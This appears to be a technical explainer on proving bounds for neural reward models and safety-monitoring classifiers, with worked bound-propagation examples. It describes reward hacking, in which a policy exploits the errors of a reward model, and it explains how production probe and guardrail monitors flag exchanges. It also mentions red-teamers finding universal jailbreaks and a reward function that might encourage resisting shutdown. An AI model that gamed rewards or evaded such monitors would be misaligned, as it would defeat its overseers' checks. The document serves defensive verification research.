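# Formal verification of neural reward models and monitoring classifiers

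## What reward models and monitors compute, and what a proof about them states

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a set, by calculating over the whole set at once. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. Researchers developed these methods largely on image classifiers and machine controllers, and a few have since turned to two kinds of network that the safety of large language models partly depends on. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, having learned to predict which responses people prefer. Developers use this number to train other models. A *monitoring classifier* outputs a score for harmful or unwanted content or behaviour. When the score is high, the surrounding system blocks the exchange or sends it on for closer review.

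A reward model and a monitoring classifier each output a single number, so a proof about either one bounds how high or how low that number can go on a given set of inputs. These bounds are hard to prove because the network may have tens of billions of parameters.

### Reward models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the usual architecture, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers, in which they influence one another. The vectors inside the network are its hidden states. To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and put a linear function in its place, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The large network that remains is the *backbone*, and the small new part is the *head*. For a prompt x and a response y,

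r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the last hidden state at the final token, typically a vector of thousands of numbers. The vector w contains learned weights and has the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In the standard recipe, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers discard the outputs at every position but the last. Backbones range from about 350 million parameters to more than 70 billion. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model.

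The training data are pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula gives every item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing p as eʳ turns this into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs, the loss

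L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns it a 0.88 probability of winning and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, so a statement such as "the reward stays below 5" is meaningful only for one particular trained model, whereas a statement about a gap remains true after any such shift. The loss also keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens, so training sets no level at which a reward is high enough. The head sets no such level either. *CRISP* (2026), which adds heads of this kind to two small language models, calls their output an unbounded scalar score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already noted that networks built from piecewise-linear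 functions extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward can approach plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs.

Because developers train other models against r, its extreme values can matter more than its average accuracy. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a language model, the *policy*, until its responses score high; in best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses and keep the top scorer. Both procedures search for inputs on which r is large, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training "proxy" reward models on its preferences. In over-optimisation, or reward hacking, the proxy score typically keeps rising while true quality improves for a while and then declines, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*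 (2023) describes. How bad this can get depends on the tail of the reward model's error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) splits the learned reward into a true utility V and an error X, and considers training with the customary penalty for drifting away from the original policy. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with about as much true utility as the policy had before training. If X is light-tailed and independent of V, optimisation does increase true utility. A proved upper bound on the reward of every response the policy can produce would rule out a heavy upper tail in X, provided that V is bounded below, but the top-scoring response could still be bad.

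### Monitoring classifiers

A monitor in its simplest form does the same arithmetic and adds two steps. It computes the *logit* w·h + b, applies the sigmoid, and compares the result with a threshold τ:

flag the exchange if σ(w·h + b) > τ

Since σ is strictly increasing, the condition is equivalent to w·h + b > ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.8, the logit must exceed about 1.39. A proof about the verdict can therefore use the logit without the sigmoid.

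Such monitors are either guardrail models or probes. A guardrail model is a separate language model that runs over the prompt, the response or both. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as examples that already decide at scale whether to block or allow an output. A *probe* takes as input the activations that the guarded model already computes while processing the text, so it needs no backbone of its own and adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a linear probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

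Current systems combine the two. Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange as the model writes its response. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of exchanges in a month-long trial on production traffic. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

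Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. The linear probe averages w·h over all tokens. Others first pass each activation through a small network, weight the tokens by attention, or use the highest-scoring token instead of an average. The paper also studies a cascade with two thresholds. An exchange passes if its score is below τ₁, and the system flags it if the score is τ₂ or higher. A prompted language model decides only the cases in between, which can be fewer than 10% of the total.

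How the stages are connected affects whether a proof about the probe alone can establish the system's verdict. In the two-threshold cascade, a proof that the probe's score is at least τ₂ throughout a region determines the cascade's verdict there, whatever the language model would have answered. In the Anthropic system, a high probe score only triggers the second stage, so a proof of detection would also need a lower bound on the logit of the separate classifier, which is a full language model.

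### What a verifier decides

Write f for the number in question, a reward or a logit, and X for the *input region*, the set of inputs that the proof is to cover. Usually X is a box: for each coordinate of an input vector, a lowest and a highest allowed value. The vectors may be embeddings, into which the first layer turns the tokens, or hidden states further up. The claim that f never exceeds c on X is then a claim about one optimisation problem,

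max f(x) over all x in X ≤ c

and the claim that f stays above t is the claim that the minimum of f over X exceeds t.

Computing the exact maximum of a deep network is usually infeasible, so many verifiers compute a number U that is provably no smaller than the maximum. If U ≤ c, the property holds at every point of X, and the calculation is a *certificate*. A single point of X at which f exceeds c is a *counterexample* and proves the property false. If U > c and no counterexample has been found, the property may or may not hold. Suppose the true maximum is 3.0 and the verifier computes U = 3.4. It can certify a ceiling of 3.5. A ceiling of 3.2 also holds, but the verifier cannot prove it because U exceeds the true maximum by 0.4, a gap called the bound's *looseness*.

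Attacks can establish only a lower bound on the same maximum. If testers try a million inputs and the highest score they find is 2.6, the maximum is at least 2.6, but it could be higher, because a box of real-valued vectors contains infinitely many points that nobody tried. No number of failed attacks establishes an upper bound. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) make this objection to red-teaming, the practice of paying people to defeat a system, which is how developers mostly support their safety claims for guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues report an example from an earlier two-stage version of their system. Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding any one method that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions, but experts outside the programme found methods general enough to count as universal.

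A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound. The bounding method with U is sound but, on its own, incomplete, as the ceiling of 3.2 illustrates.

Other verifiers search for a violation directly. The user gives a solver the negation of the property ("there is an x in X with f(x) > c"). If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), no such x exists and the property holds. If it returns "satisfiable" (SAT), a counterexample exists. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses this method to check whether a network is a valid proof of stability for a control system, with a solver that is sound and complete for polynomials.

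Exact search limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes one early method that was tested on networks with fewer than ten neurons. Reluplex and Planet, two solvers from 2017, were built for neural networks and handle the common ReLU function, max(0, z), but the networks they can verify are still far smaller than a language model.

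Papers also use some of this vocabulary for statistical guarantees, which mean something else. The certificates from Lamb and colleagues limit a safety judge's *average* error over exchanges drawn from a fixed distribution, and they hold with 95% probability over the choice of the sample. A judge with a certified average error of 5% may still fail on every text of some rare kind. The guarantee also no longer holds if users change what they send, as an attacker does. *VeriBound* (2026) has "formal verification" in its title because formal tools help to train the reward models it studies, but its bounds on those models are statistical.

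### Properties one can ask for

Four properties cover most of what researchers have tried to prove, or might want to, about these networks.

| Property | Statement | As an optimisation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on reward | r(x, y) ≤ c for every (x, y) in X | max r ≤ c |
| Detection throughout a region | σ(w·h + b) > τ for every h in X | min (w·h + b) > ln(τ/(1 − τ)) |
| Preference order kept | r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) for every (x, y₁, y₂) in X | min [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] > 0 |
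| Sign unchanged when weights vary | sign A(w′) = sign A(w) for every w′ with ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ε | min [A(w′) · sign A(w)] > 0 |

The ceiling is the property most directly relevant to over-optimisation, but training leaves the reward scale arbitrary, so someone has to choose c. For detection, X should contain representations of harmful content and little else. Proving that a monitor never triggers on a region of harmless content means bounding its maximum score over that region, whereas detection requires a bound on the minimum. The preference order suits reward models because they learn from differences between rewards, in which the constant b cancels. For example, it could require a correct answer to score higher than a wrong one across a range of wordings.

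Unlike the other properties, the sign property keeps the texts fixed and varies the reward model's weights. Its region consists of the weight vectors w′ within a distance ε of the trained ones. A is the *advantage* of a response, its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The sign of A decides whether a training step raises or lowers that response's probability. A response whose sign flips after a tiny change to the reward model is therefore a poor basis for an update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this observation.

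Each of these statements applies only to its region X, and a suitable region is hard to choose for text. In image recognition, X is often a small ball around a picture, containing every image whose pixels each differ only slightly from the original's. Kezins and colleagues note that no comparable neighbourhood exists for sequences of tokens. A box of vectors is convenient for calculation, but many of its points correspond to no text. A certificate over the box still covers every text whose vectors fall inside it, but a counterexample may be a point that no prompt can reach. Sets made of actual texts avoid this problem but need other techniques.

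### How far proofs have come

Leike and colleagues proposed the formal verification of reward functions in 2018, when the largest verified networks had just passed a million parameters. They hoped to check, for example, whether a reward function encourages an agent to resist being switched off. They also noted that, however much computing power is available, a proof that a system meets a learned specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate.

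Later progress has been on the head. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues determined exactly whether the heads of three guardrail classifiers meet their thresholds over regions of hidden states. Ono and colleagues' certificates cover changes to a reward model's head weights. Both take the hidden state h as given and prove nothing about how the backbone produces it. No published proof appears to cover a complete language-model reward model, from the input vectors to the score, and Kezins and colleagues call such end-to-end analysis an open problem. Exact solvers do not scale to networks of this depth, and the bounds from faster methods loosen with each layer until they are too wide to be informative.

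## Forward bounds: carrying input ranges through the network

Forward bounds are limits on each neuron's value that follow from the input region alone. A verifier starts with the box of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. The range at the last layer bounds the reward or logit. Verifiers built on exact solvers usually start with forward bounds too, because they need a range for every neuron to encode the network for the solver.

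### Interval bounds

Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b and each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A neuron's value is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight at its lower limit. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the rule in matrix form:

upper limit of z = max(0, W)·u + min(0, W)·l + b

lower limit of z = max(0, W)·l + min(0, W)·u + b

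Here max(0, W) keeps the positive weights and replaces the others with zero, and min(0, W) does the same for the negative ones. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Alternating the two rules through the layers gives a range for the output, and takes as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations of the network.

For a single linear layer over a box these limits are exact, since some corner of the box reaches each of them. Looseness appears once a later layer combines neurons that share inputs. A very small reward model is enough to show it:

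z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the goal is to prove that the reward f stays below 2.5. The two neurons are part of a larger network in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

Interval arithmetic puts z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2] and each ReLU output in [0, 2], so it gives f ≤ 4. The true maximum is 2. The function f equals 2x₁ where both neurons are positive, x₁ + |x₂| where only one is, and 0 elsewhere. None of these exceeds 2, and f equals 2 at every point with x₁ = 1. The property is therefore true, but the bound of 4 is too loose to prove it.

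For f to reach 4, both z₁ and z₂ would have to equal 2. This is impossible because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Each range is correct for its own neuron, but the two ranges don't show which values can occur together.

### Linear relaxation and back-substitution

A verifier can keep some of that information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of earlier neurons instead of a number. Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU does, unless its range lies entirely on one side of zero. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. Such a neuron is *stable* and adds no error. An *unstable* neuron has l < 0 < u, and two lines enclose it:

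αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l),  for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). The line and the ReLU form a triangle with its third corner at the origin, hence the name *triangle relaxation*. The line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For the range [−2, 2], the slope is ½ and the largest gap is 1. Smooth activation functions such as GELU, common in language models, need different lines, but the procedure is the same. Attention layers are harder because they multiply hidden states by one another.

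CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) combine these lines by *back-substitution*. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. It then replaces each z by its linear formula in the previous layer's outputs, collects the coefficients, and repeats these steps one layer earlier until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound, the verifier reverses the choice of lines. Although the substitution runs from output to input, it uses no assumption about the output, so this is still a forward bound.

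What remains is a linear function a·x + c. To turn it into a number, the verifier sets each input to its upper limit where the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit where it is negative. If the box has centre x₀ and extends ε in each direction, the maximum is

a·x₀ + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + c

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs enter f with weight 1, so both take their upper line:

f ≤ ½(z₁ + 2) + ½(z₂ + 2) = ½(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

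The improvement from 4 to 3 comes entirely from the last substitution, in which x₂ cancels. If the verifier had stopped at ½(z₁ + z₂) + 2 and inserted the ranges of z₁ and z₂, it would have obtained 4 again. As Zelazny and colleagues point out, replacing a ReLU by a line can only loosen the expression, but the verifier can then evaluate it over a more accurate set of values. In this example the net effect is a tighter bound, but a bound of 3 still does not prove that f stays below 2.5.

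With a second hidden layer the signs of the weights begin to matter. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through such a network, with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]:

p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂,  p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

q₁ = 4 ReLU(p₁) − 2 ReLU(p₂),  q₂ = 2 ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂)

g = −2 ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂)

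Interval arithmetic gives q₁ the range [−36, 28], q₂ the range [0, 32] and g the range [−56, 32]. For a lower bound on g by back-substitution, ReLU(q₁) has a negative weight and takes its upper line, 0.4375q₁ + 15.75. The neuron q₂ is stable and needs no line. Substituting the formulas for q₁ and q₂ gives

g ≥ −1.5 ReLU(p₁) + 2.75 ReLU(p₂) − 31.5

Replacing ReLU(p₁) with its upper line and ReLU(p₂) with its lower line, with α set to 0, gives g ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.9. The right-hand side has its minimum, −42, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3. The exact range is about −33 to 18.9, so back-substitution removes roughly three fifths of the excess in the interval bounds at each end.

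Much of the remaining excess comes from the range [−36, 28], which set the slope and height of the line for q₁. The true maximum of q₁ is 22, and using it in place of 28 gives g ≥ −34.6 instead of −42. Tight intermediate bounds are therefore worth the extra computation, and verifiers often run a separate back-substitution for every unstable hidden neuron, starting with the earliest layers. The amount of computation grows with the number of such neurons and with their depth. A faster variant carries linear functions of the inputs forward from layer to layer, but its bounds are generally looser.

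### Where the remaining looseness comes from

Back-substitution accounts for the inputs that z₁ and z₂ share, but the bound of 3 is still too high by 1. The remaining error comes from relaxing the neurons. The upper line for ReLU(z₁) is exact only where z₁ is −2 or 2, at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) of the input box. The line for ReLU(z₂) is exact only at the other two corners. At every corner, one line is exact and the other is too high by 1.

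The two errors add up to at least 1 everywhere in the box. Zelazny and colleagues call an upper bound like x₁ + 2 *detached* because it doesn't touch f anywhere in the box. Lowering it by 1 gives x₁ + 1, which is still a valid upper bound and has a maximum of 2.

These errors compound in a deep network. Each unstable neuron adds some error, which the following layers multiply by their weights. The next neurons then have wider computed ranges, which make more of them unstable and their triangles larger. For a symmetric range [−r, r], the upper line's maximum error is r/2, so it doubles when the range doubles.

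A proof can fail abruptly as the input region grows. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025), back-substitution alone proved all 50 properties of ResNet34, an image classifier with 21.8 million parameters, for brightness changes of size 10⁻⁴, but none at 10⁻³. A brightness change moves all pixels together, so the region has far fewer dimensions than a box that lets every coordinate of a hidden state vary independently. Judging by parameter count alone would therefore overstate how close such results come to language models.

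### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice affects the final bound. DeepPoly sets α to 0 if |l| ≥ u and to 1 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. α-CROWN (2021) optimizes all these slopes by gradient descent on the final bound. Since every α in this range gives a valid lower line, the bound is sound whenever the search stops.

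α-CROWN verified more images than DeepPoly in tests on four small classifiers of handwritten digits, with 510 to 1,610 neurons. For each image, the verifier had to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.015 or 0.026 could not alter the predicted digit. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), DeepPoly proved this for 893 images. Zelazny and colleagues used the same networks and perturbation sizes, and their implementation of α-CROWN proved it for 1,087.

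In the two-neuron example, tuning α achieves nothing. Both ReLUs have positive weights, so the upper bound on f never uses a lower line.

A verifier can keep the whole triangle for every neuron and use a linear-programming solver to find the best bound that all the triangles together allow. In 2019 Salman and colleagues showed that the fast propagation methods of the time could not do better than this linear program. They named the limit the *convex relaxation barrier* and found in experiments that it was often too loose to be useful. In the two-neuron example, the linear program also returns 3, because it can choose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and set both ReLU outputs to 1.5, although each output is actually 1 at that point.

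On the four digit classifiers, the linear program verified 1,075 images. α-CROWN verified 12 more, but its figure comes from separate code, so the difference means little. Attacks failed to find a counterexample for 3,474 images, which is the most any sound verifier could verify. Most of the shortfall therefore remains even when a solver makes the best possible use of the triangles.

### Tighter relaxations

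The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of the single number z. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier by relaxing the ReLU as a function of the several inputs from which the neuron computes z. Their theorem describes the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron when those inputs range over a box. For the first neuron of the example it yields two upper bounds:

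ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1  and  ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + 1

Both are easy to check, since neither input can exceed 1 or fall below −1. The triangle's upper line, ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2), is the average of the two, so the smaller of them is always at least as tight. For the second neuron, the theorem gives x₁ + 1 and 1 − x₂. Choosing x₂ + 1 for the first neuron and 1 − x₂ for the second gives

f ≤ (x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₂) = 2

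This is the true maximum, and it proves the property without considering the two neurons jointly.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities. Instead of listing them all, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the one a proposed solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast method, FastC2V, first runs ordinary back-substitution and reconstructs the neuron values that give the resulting bound. Where these values violate an inequality, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality, then runs back-substitution again. A slower method, OptC2V, adds the inequalities to the linear program.

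Zelazny and colleagues' method, DeepMIP, tightens the detached bounds. At each step of back-substitution, it finds the smallest total error of the lines it has just inserted and subtracts that error from the bound. In the two-neuron example the error is 1, which turns x₁ + 2 into x₁ + 1. Finding the minimum requires mixed-integer programming, in which a solver chooses whether each ReLU is on or off. This problem is smaller than verifying the whole network because it involves only one layer of ReLUs at a time. For the larger network that contains these two neurons, back-substitution alone gives an upper bound of 6.6, and DeepMIP gives 6, which is the true maximum.

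DeepMIP needs one solver call for each layer it substitutes through. The experiments used a shorter variant, MiniMIP, which calls the solver only at the first hidden layer. The table combines the two papers' results on the four digit classifiers. The results for DeepPoly, the linear program, FastC2V and OptC2V come from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, and the other three come from Zelazny and colleagues. PRIMA is an earlier method that relaxes groups of neurons jointly. The times are averages for the largest of the four networks and are only roughly comparable, since the two groups used different machines and code.

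| Method | Treatment of unstable neurons | Images proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | Fixed lines | 893 | 5.6 |
| Linear program | All triangles at once | 1,075 | 2,825 |
| α-CROWN | Lower slopes tuned by gradient descent | 1,087 | 257 |
| FastC2V | Tighter upper bounds in terms of the neuron's inputs | 1,417 | 57 |
| OptC2V | The same inequalities added to the linear program | 1,942 | 3,451 |
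| PRIMA | Groups of neurons relaxed jointly | 2,183 | 462 |
| MiniMIP | Smallest joint error subtracted | 2,378 | 1,121 |

FastC2V verifies more images than the linear program in about a fiftieth of the time, so at this scale using a better relaxation helps more than solving a poor one exactly. MiniMIP verifies more than twice as many images as α-CROWN but takes about 5.6 times as long over the four networks. For roughly 1,100 images, MiniMIP still found no proof and the attacks found no counterexample. The largest of these classifiers has 1,610 neurons, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in a single hidden state of many language models.

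### Cheaper passes

The method of Kouvaros and colleagues reduces the time needed to compute the bounds without changing them. A verifier uses a hidden neuron's range only to choose the lines that bound its ReLU. If a partly completed back-substitution already shows that the neuron's lower limit is at least 0, the ReLU is exactly linear and a sharper range would not help. The method checks for this as it moves back through the layers, using linear bounds from an earlier, faster forward pass. It then drops the neurons it has found to be stable and continues with the rest.

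The test takes time, so a heuristic estimates at each layer whether running it will save time overall. Running times fell by up to 39% on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, and by up to 51% on TinyYOLO, a small object detector. They rose by up to 18% for some large input regions, where few neurons are stable. In a complete verifier, which also splits the problem into cases, the largest reduction on ResNet18 was 27%. A faster verifier can check more cases in the same time, but a single pass that failed before will still fail.

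### Ranges estimated by sampling

PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates the intermediate ranges, which made such a difference in their two-layer example. It runs the network on random points from the input region and records the smallest and largest value of every neuron. It then runs CROWN or a later variant with these observed ranges in place of proved ones. An observed range may be narrower than the true range, and a line fitted to it may then cut through the ReLU instead of enclosing it, so the final bound is no longer certain to hold.

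Marzari and colleagues offer two probabilistic guarantees. One, based on a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks, needs no assumption about how a neuron's values are distributed. For a single neuron, about 4,600 samples suffice for 99% confidence that the observed range covers 99.9% of the region. But the remaining 0.1% may contain the inputs that an attacker or a policy in training would search for.

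The other guarantee is meant to cover every point of the region. It widens each range by a margin that the method estimates from the most extreme sampled values. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest, the lower limit becomes

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1)

where p is the accepted probability of error and the exponent a describes how thinly the values spread out near their minimum. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It holds in the limit of many samples and only if the values near the minimum follow a particular type of distribution. The method also has to estimate a from the same samples. For a network with m neurons, the stated confidence that all ranges are correct is at least 1 − 2mp.

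With 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN did, averaged over ten images per network. They were at least 1.4 times as large as those certified by α-CROWN and two newer variants. In another of the paper's experiments, on a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once 1 − p exceeded 0.995. But for a network of 1,000 neurons, 99% confidence under the formula 1 − 2mp requires p to be about 0.000005, which puts 1 − p at about 0.999995. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the confidence level in the second experiment refers to the whole network.

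The two-layer example also shows that the margin can be too small. Even after widening, the upper limits for p₁ and q₂ are 6.99 and 19.92, below the true maxima of 7 and 20, which both occur at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The final bounds on g, −34.9 and 24.3, still enclose the true range, but only because the relaxation is loose enough to absorb the errors.

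## Backward constraint propagation: using the output condition to tighten the bounds

A hidden neuron's forward range must cover every input in the region, including the many whose reward is far below the ceiling. Backward constraint propagation restricts the calculation to inputs that would break the property. The verifier assumes such an input exists, works out which values the neurons would have to take, and looks for a contradiction.

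### Reasoning from an assumed violation

Suppose the goal is to prove that a reward f stays below a ceiling c for every input in X. An input that violates this property has f(x) ≥ c. The verifier uses that condition to derive a range for each neuron in the last hidden layer, then for each neuron in the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. It intersects each new range with the forward range of the same neuron. If an intersection is empty, no input in X can reach c, which proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier recomputes the forward bounds from the narrower ranges and repeats the backward pass.

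The narrowed ranges are valid only for violating inputs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) accordingly defines a lemma as a constraint on hidden neurons that must hold whenever the input condition and the output condition both hold. A lemma derived for a ceiling of 2.5 also applies to a ceiling of 3, since any input with a reward of at least 3 also has a reward of at least 2.5. It might not hold for a ceiling of 2.2 or for an ordinary input with a low reward.

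Back-substitution, which Marzari and colleagues call "backward propagation", differs from this method because it assumes nothing about the output. In Luna, a tool described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), the property enters only in the final pass, where it determines which combination of outputs to bound. The hidden-layer ranges used in that pass still cover inputs that are far from violating the property.

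### Inverse rules for sums and ReLUs

The forward rule for a sum adds up the ranges of its terms. The inverse rule starts from a condition on the sum and solves for one term. If a₁ + … + aₙ ≥ c, then

aₖ ≥ c − (the sum of the upper limits of all the other terms)

An upper limit on the sum gives upper limits on the terms in the same way. Albool and Shoukry (2026) state the rule for a full network layer in *BernBRS*. The verifier subtracts the bias and the extreme values of the other terms, then divides by the weight of the remaining term. A negative weight swaps the two ends of the range. A neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, each of which gives a range for it, and the verifier intersects these ranges.

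For a ReLU with output a = ReLU(z), the inverse rule depends on which limit is known:

- If a ≥ m for some m > 0, then z ≥ m, and the neuron is active.
- If a ≤ M for some M ≥ 0, then z ≤ M.
- If the only lower limit on a is 0, z may be as negative as before.

General-purpose constraint solvers use rules of this type for many operations. POUNCE, a nonlinear optimisation package, has them for products, quotients, exponentials and square roots, which all occur in transformers. Some of these rules are weak. The package narrows a in a·b = z only if the range of b excludes zero. It leaves the range unchanged for sines and cosines, which is always sound.

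These rules settle the two-neuron example from the forward section, in which f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the goal is to prove f < 2.5. Interval arithmetic gave f ≤ 4 and back-substitution gave f ≤ 3, so neither proved it. Now assume f ≥ 2.5. Each ReLU output is at most 2, so each must be at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Both outputs are positive, so both neurons are active and

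f = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2

This contradicts f ≥ 2.5, so no violating input exists.

The last step used algebra to cancel x₂. A solver that stores only a range for each variable cannot do this, but it can still reach a contradiction by alternating backward and forward passes.

| Pass | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ and z₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial forward pass | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [0, 4] |
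| Round 1, backward from f ≥ 2.5 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 2] | [2.5, 4] |
| Round 1, forward | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [2.5, 3] |
| Round 2, backward | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0] | [1, 1.5] | [2.5, 3] |
| Round 2, forward | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | empty |

In the first round, z₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 1 give x₂ ≥ −0.5, while z₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 1 give x₂ ≤ 0.5. The next forward pass therefore limits z₁ and z₂ to at most 1.5, so the output condition now requires each ReLU output to be at least 1. This forces x₂ = 0. Then neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 1, so f is at most 2 and no value of f meets the output condition.

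A ceiling c closer to the true maximum of 2 takes more rounds, because each round lowers the upper limit on z₁ and z₂ by c − 2. A ceiling of 2.1 takes ten rounds.

The passes can also stop tightening the bounds before they reach the exact range. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) gives the example of a network with one input x in [−2, 2] and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1). If the output must lie between 1 and 1.02, the exact range of x is [0, 0.01]. The interval rules narrow x to [−0.02, 0.02] in two rounds, and further rounds change nothing.

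Wide layers are a greater obstacle. Let U be the forward upper bound on the sum, and let term k range from lₖ to uₖ. The inverse rule gives this term a new lower limit of

uₖ − (U − c)

This tightens the bound only if U − c, the forward bound's overshoot above the ceiling, is smaller than the width of the term's own range. In the two-neuron example, the overshoot is 1.5 and each term has a width of 2, so the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.5. The head of a reward model adds up thousands of terms. If 4,096 coordinates contribute equally wide ranges, the overshoot must be less than 0.025% of the total width for the rule to narrow any of them.

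### Putting the output condition into a linear bound

A verifier can also combine linear relaxations with the output condition by means of a *multiplier*, a number γ ≥ 0 that sets how strongly the condition counts. In the example, every violating input has 2.5 − f ≤ 0, and therefore

z₁ ≥ z₁ + γ(2.5 − f)

The verifier can minimise the right-hand side over the whole input box, without imposing f ≥ 2.5, and the result is still a valid lower limit on z₁ for violating inputs. Back-substitution has already supplied f ≤ x₁ + 2. Inserting this bound gives

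z₁ + γ(2.5 − f) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + γ(0.5 − x₁) = (1 − γ)x₁ + x₂ + 0.5γ

The minimum over the box is −|1 − γ| − 1 + 0.5γ. At γ = 0 it is −2, the ordinary forward bound. It rises to −0.5 at γ = 1, where the x₁ terms cancel, and then falls. The best lower bound this gives is therefore z₁ ≥ −0.5, and the same calculation gives z₂ ≥ −0.5.

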